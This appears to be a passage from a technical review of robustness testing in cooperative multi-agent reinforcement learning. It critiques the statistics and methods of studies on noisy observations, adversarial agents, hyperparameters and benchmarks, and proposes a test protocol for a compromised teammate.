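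Exploration noise could explain resistance to small random errors, but it fits the other results less well. It disturbs every agent slightly, whereas MADDPG stood out in attacks on a single agent, and Li and colleagues conclude that robustness to one kind of disturbance does not imply robustness to the other. They also trained MADDPG with five noise levels between 0.001 and 1. If the noise caused the robustness, more of it should have helped, at least up to a point, but they report that the effect of more exploration depended on the task.

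The advantage of MAPPO and HAPPO under noisy observations has been attributed to their use of a centralised critic. MADDPG has a centralised critic too, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The greedy attack also differed between methods, so comparing their results partly means comparing two attacks. Against MADDPG, the attacker can use the Q-function. MAPPO and HAPPO have critics that estimate only state values, so the attacker has to use the policy's least likely action instead.

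### Does robustness carry over?

Li and colleagues (2025) also measured how closely performance under one kind of uncertainty tracked performance under the others. Correlations between observation, action and environment uncertainty were significantly lower than correlations within each category. Attacks on one agent and attacks on all agents also differed significantly in this way. They conclude that robustness doesn't carry over from one category to another, or from attacks on all agents to attacks on one.

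The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger. The published statistics imply 156 data points for the comparison of categories, but 13 kinds of uncertainty form only 78 pairs. They imply 144 for the comparison of one agent with all, but the 12 kinds that target agents form only 66 pairs. Since 156 is 13 × 12 and 144 is 12 × 12, the calculation seems to have counted each pair twice and, in the second comparison, to have included each kind's perfect correlation with itself.

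Counting each pair once would roughly halve the test statistics, which measure how far the groups differ relative to the variation within them.

| Comparison | Score | Published statistic | Roughly halved | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between categories | Robustness | 9.5 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Between categories | Resilience | 14.5 | 7.1 | 3.1 |
| One agent and all agents | Robustness | 4.4 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
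| One agent and all agents | Resilience | 7.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

If this reading is right, the difference between categories remains significant, but the difference between one agent and all agents does not.

The two kinds of attack also differ in strength. The main text and the appendix give different probabilities for the learned attack on one agent (0.2 and 1), and a probability of 1 would make it a complete takeover. A team that tolerates occasional errors may fail against a takeover because it is more severe, regardless of how many agents are attacked.

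These correlations come from teams that trained without disturbances. They show that a team that happens to tolerate one kind of uncertainty may not tolerate another, but they don't show whether training against one kind protects against another. Li and colleagues cite earlier work on that question. M3DDPG supports their view that such training may not carry over, since it prepares agents for small shifts by everyone and can fail when one agent deviates a lot.

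Their other example is EIR-MAPPO. The 2025 study cites the EIR-MAPPO paper as evidence that policies trained against disturbed actions remain vulnerable to disturbed observations. But in that paper, Li and colleagues (2023) report that EIR-MAPPO stayed robust to disturbed observations it had not encountered in training. They found that RMAAC, which trains against disturbed observations, did poorly against disturbed actions. The 2025 study presents no new test of EIR-MAPPO and may have the two methods reversed, although several of the same researchers worked on both papers.

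The 2023 paper argues that a disturbed observation matters only because it changes what an agent does, so it amounts to a disturbed action. This is convincing if one agent has a faulty sensor, since its teammates face the same problem as if its motor were faulty. In the 2023 tests, the noise affected one agent. If it affects every agent, the defenders also see the situation wrongly and may misjudge who is compromised. EIR-MAPPO could therefore withstand one faulty sensor and still be vulnerable to noise across the whole team.

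### Hyperparameters and the choice of the best version

In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing a hyperparameter had a larger effect than changing the algorithm. The largest effect of a single change was 190% for clean performance and 1,123% for robustness. Each percentage is the change in score divided by the default team's lead over an untrained team, and that lead can be very small under attack. If the default team scores 1 point more than the untrained team and a new version scores 12 points more, the change counts as 1,100%.

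The table gives the average effects of some common choices on clean performance, robustness and resilience.

| Choice | What it does | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Faster learning for the critic | Lets value estimates keep up with the changing policies | Better |
| Leaky ReLU | Keeps a small slope for negative inputs, where an ordinary ReLU outputs zero | Better |
| Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) | Combines estimates of an action's advantage over several time spans | Worse |
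| PopArt | Rescales the critic's targets during training | Worse |
| Parameter sharing | Gives all agents the same network | Worse, but useful in traffic control |

The effects depend heavily on the task. In further tests of MAPPO's clean performance, removing parameter sharing lowered the return from 18.6 to 11.6 in a StarCraft battle with three marines, but raised it from 19,273 to 28,280 on a simulated HalfCheetah robot. Removing GAE cut the HalfCheetah return to 6,629. The benefits of individual settings also don't simply add up. When Li and colleagues (2025) analysed the best combinations of settings, faster critic learning still helped, but Leaky ReLU and training without GAE had negative weights.

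The statistical tests probably overstate how certain the average effects are. Several use 162 pairs of results, which matches 18 tasks × 3 algorithms × 3 scores. Each team's three scores therefore seem to count as independent evidence, although a team that has learned its task well will tend to do better on all three.

Li and colleagues also recommend early stopping, which they define as saving the version of a team that had the highest combined score for clean performance, robustness and resilience during training. They found that this version was significantly better than the final one. But the final version is one of the candidates, so the saved version can never have a lower combined score on those measurements.

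On average, early stopping raised robustness by 13.6% and the other two scores by less than 3%. Choosing the version with the highest measurement can appear to help even when it makes no difference. If ten versions are equally good and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest measurement will be about 1.5 too high on average. Some of the improvement may be real, since robustness can keep changing after clean performance has levelled off. Testing the saved version on new episodes would remove the effect of lucky measurements, and testing it against new kinds of attack would show whether the benefit extends beyond the attacks used to choose it.

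The same problem affects the study's largest claim, that choosing the best hyperparameters for each task raised robustness by 34.8% on average. A follow-up with ERNIE provides better evidence, because ERNIE's own results played no part in choosing its hyperparameters. The researchers trained ERNIE with the settings that had worked best for ordinary methods, and its robustness rose by 65.8%. Comparisons between a carefully tuned defence and an untuned baseline may therefore credit the defence with gains that come from tuning.

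### Two disturbances at once

Testing one disturbance at a time can make a team look safer than it is. In *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL Using Curriculum Learning*, Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues (2023) trained teams to handle two disturbances at once. Their curriculum, a sequence of increasingly hard tasks, begins without noise and increases it in small steps, training the team at each step until it succeeds. For noise in observations and actions, the curriculum can skip ahead to higher levels. The noise follows a bell-shaped distribution cut off at two standard deviations.

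In the main test, three agents had to occupy three landmarks without colliding. With noisy observations alone, ordinary training worked up to a noise level of 0.5, and the success rate fell to 60% at 0.55. With the curriculum, the success rate was still 94% at 1.1. The gain for noisy actions was smaller. At a noise level of 2.2, the success rate was 78% with ordinary training and 100% with the curriculum.

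The next table gives success rates for curriculum training with both kinds of noise.

| Observation noise | No action noise | Action noise 1 | Action noise 2 | Action noise 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 98% | 92% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 95% | 80% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 93% | 80% | 60% | 26% |

The team succeeds in 93% of episodes under the strongest observation noise alone, 96% under the strongest action noise alone, and 26% under both. If the two caused failures independently, the success rate under both would be about 0.93 × 0.96 = 89%. One possible reason for the difference is that an agent can correct a bad movement only if it can see where it has ended up.

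Agrawal and colleagues also used noisy rewards, which can disrupt training but do not affect a finished policy. They do not report results for all three kinds of noise together, because the combination made learning difficult and reduced robustness.

These results concern random noise, so they don't show how the teams would cope with an attacker. The researchers compared the curriculum with the same training method without it, not with defences designed for disturbed actions, such as RoM-Q. They ran each trained model 1,000 times, which gives a precise success rate for that model but doesn't show how much success varies between training runs.

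### Shared benchmarks

Researchers often test a defence in an environment they chose themselves, which may suit it unusually well. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides a common set of more than 60 tasks. Users can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment, either at random or with an adversary, and choose how often the disturbance changes, such as every step or every episode. The adversary can be any algorithm, including a language model that receives the task description, current state and reward and outputs a disturbance such as a false observation.

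In the twelve multi-agent tasks, several agents control parts of one simulated robot, so a test can disable one leg of a four-legged robot or add noise to all four. Like the robot tasks used to test adversarial minority influence, these tasks are less suited to measuring how a compromised agent misleads others. Gu and colleagues found that existing methods often fell short on difficult tasks, even with only one kind of disturbance.

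Some newer tests involve no attack. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) pairs agents with unfamiliar teammates to test two methods, AD and DPT, that are meant to adapt to a new partner from recent experience without changing their network weights. Both did somewhat better with new teammates trained by reinforcement learning than with teammates that followed hand-written rules, but neither adapted much to either kind. An unfamiliar, well-meaning partner would also be a useful comparison in tests of attacks. If a team fails with such a partner, its failure against an adversary may be due more to unfamiliarity than to the adversary's skill.

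*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) looks for starting states in which a team of familiar agents does badly without being disturbed. Its method, DisQ, compares each agent's highest Q-value, or estimated return, in a starting state. These values should be similar when agents share a reward, so if one agent's is 100 and another's is 20, they may be about to miscoordinate. DisQ runs an episode only if the gap exceeds a threshold. In most configurations tested across four environments, it exposed more failures than random or genetic search alone. It requires each agent to have its own Q-function, and it misses problems that arise only later in an episode.

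Gross and colleagues also define a failed episode as one whose return falls below a threshold calculated from the same team's normal episodes, such as a low percentile of their returns. With the threshold at the fifth percentile, about 5% of normal episodes fail by definition. If 40% fail under attack, the attack has made failure eight times as common. Failure rates defined this way can be compared between tasks with different reward scales.

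### A sound test

The test protocol of Li and colleagues (2023) has most of what a sound test of a compromised teammate needs. With an absent-agent baseline added, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train the team several times with different random seeds, then fix its policies.
2. Measure clean performance.
3. Take one agent at a time and train a new adversary to control it, using the finished policies of the others. An adversary left over from the team's own training may exploit only weaknesses that the team has since corrected.
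4. Repeat the test with the same agent acting at random, and again with it absent.
5. Report the results for each agent as well as the average.

Suppose a team of four warehouse robots earns 100 when nobody deviates, and the test gives these returns:

| Affected robot | Absent | Random actions | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 75 | 60 |
| 2 | 80 | 74 | 62 |
| 3 | 78 | 73 | 58 |
| 4 | 50 | 45 | 20 |

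The team's average return against an adversary is 50, but its return falls to 20 when the attacker takes robot 4. Most of that damage comes from losing the robot, since the team would earn only 50 without it. Adding a spare for robot 4 might therefore help more than training the others to distrust it. For robot 1, half of the damage comes from what the adversary does, so a better defence could help more.

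If the trained adversary does less damage than random actions, its training has failed and the test provides little evidence about the team's robustness. Training several adversaries for each agent and keeping the most harmful reduces this risk but takes much more computation. Testing five versions of a four-agent team, with three adversaries per agent, requires 60 training runs. The same test on the largest power-grid task, which has 38 agents, would require 570.

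There are fewer independent results than attacks. Li and colleagues (2023) attacked each agent in five trained teams, which gives 20 results when each team has four agents. If most of the variation is between teams, treating the 20 results as independent makes the margin of error about half as large as it should be.

Short tests also add uncertainty. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) averages each evaluation over 32 episodes and reports results for five seeds in StarCraft battles with noisy observations. For a team that wins half its battles, 32 episodes give a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Averaging over five such teams reduces it to about 4 points, not counting differences between training runs. The paper reports that robust training sometimes improved clean performance as well, but a gain of a few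 points would be hard to detect in a test this small.
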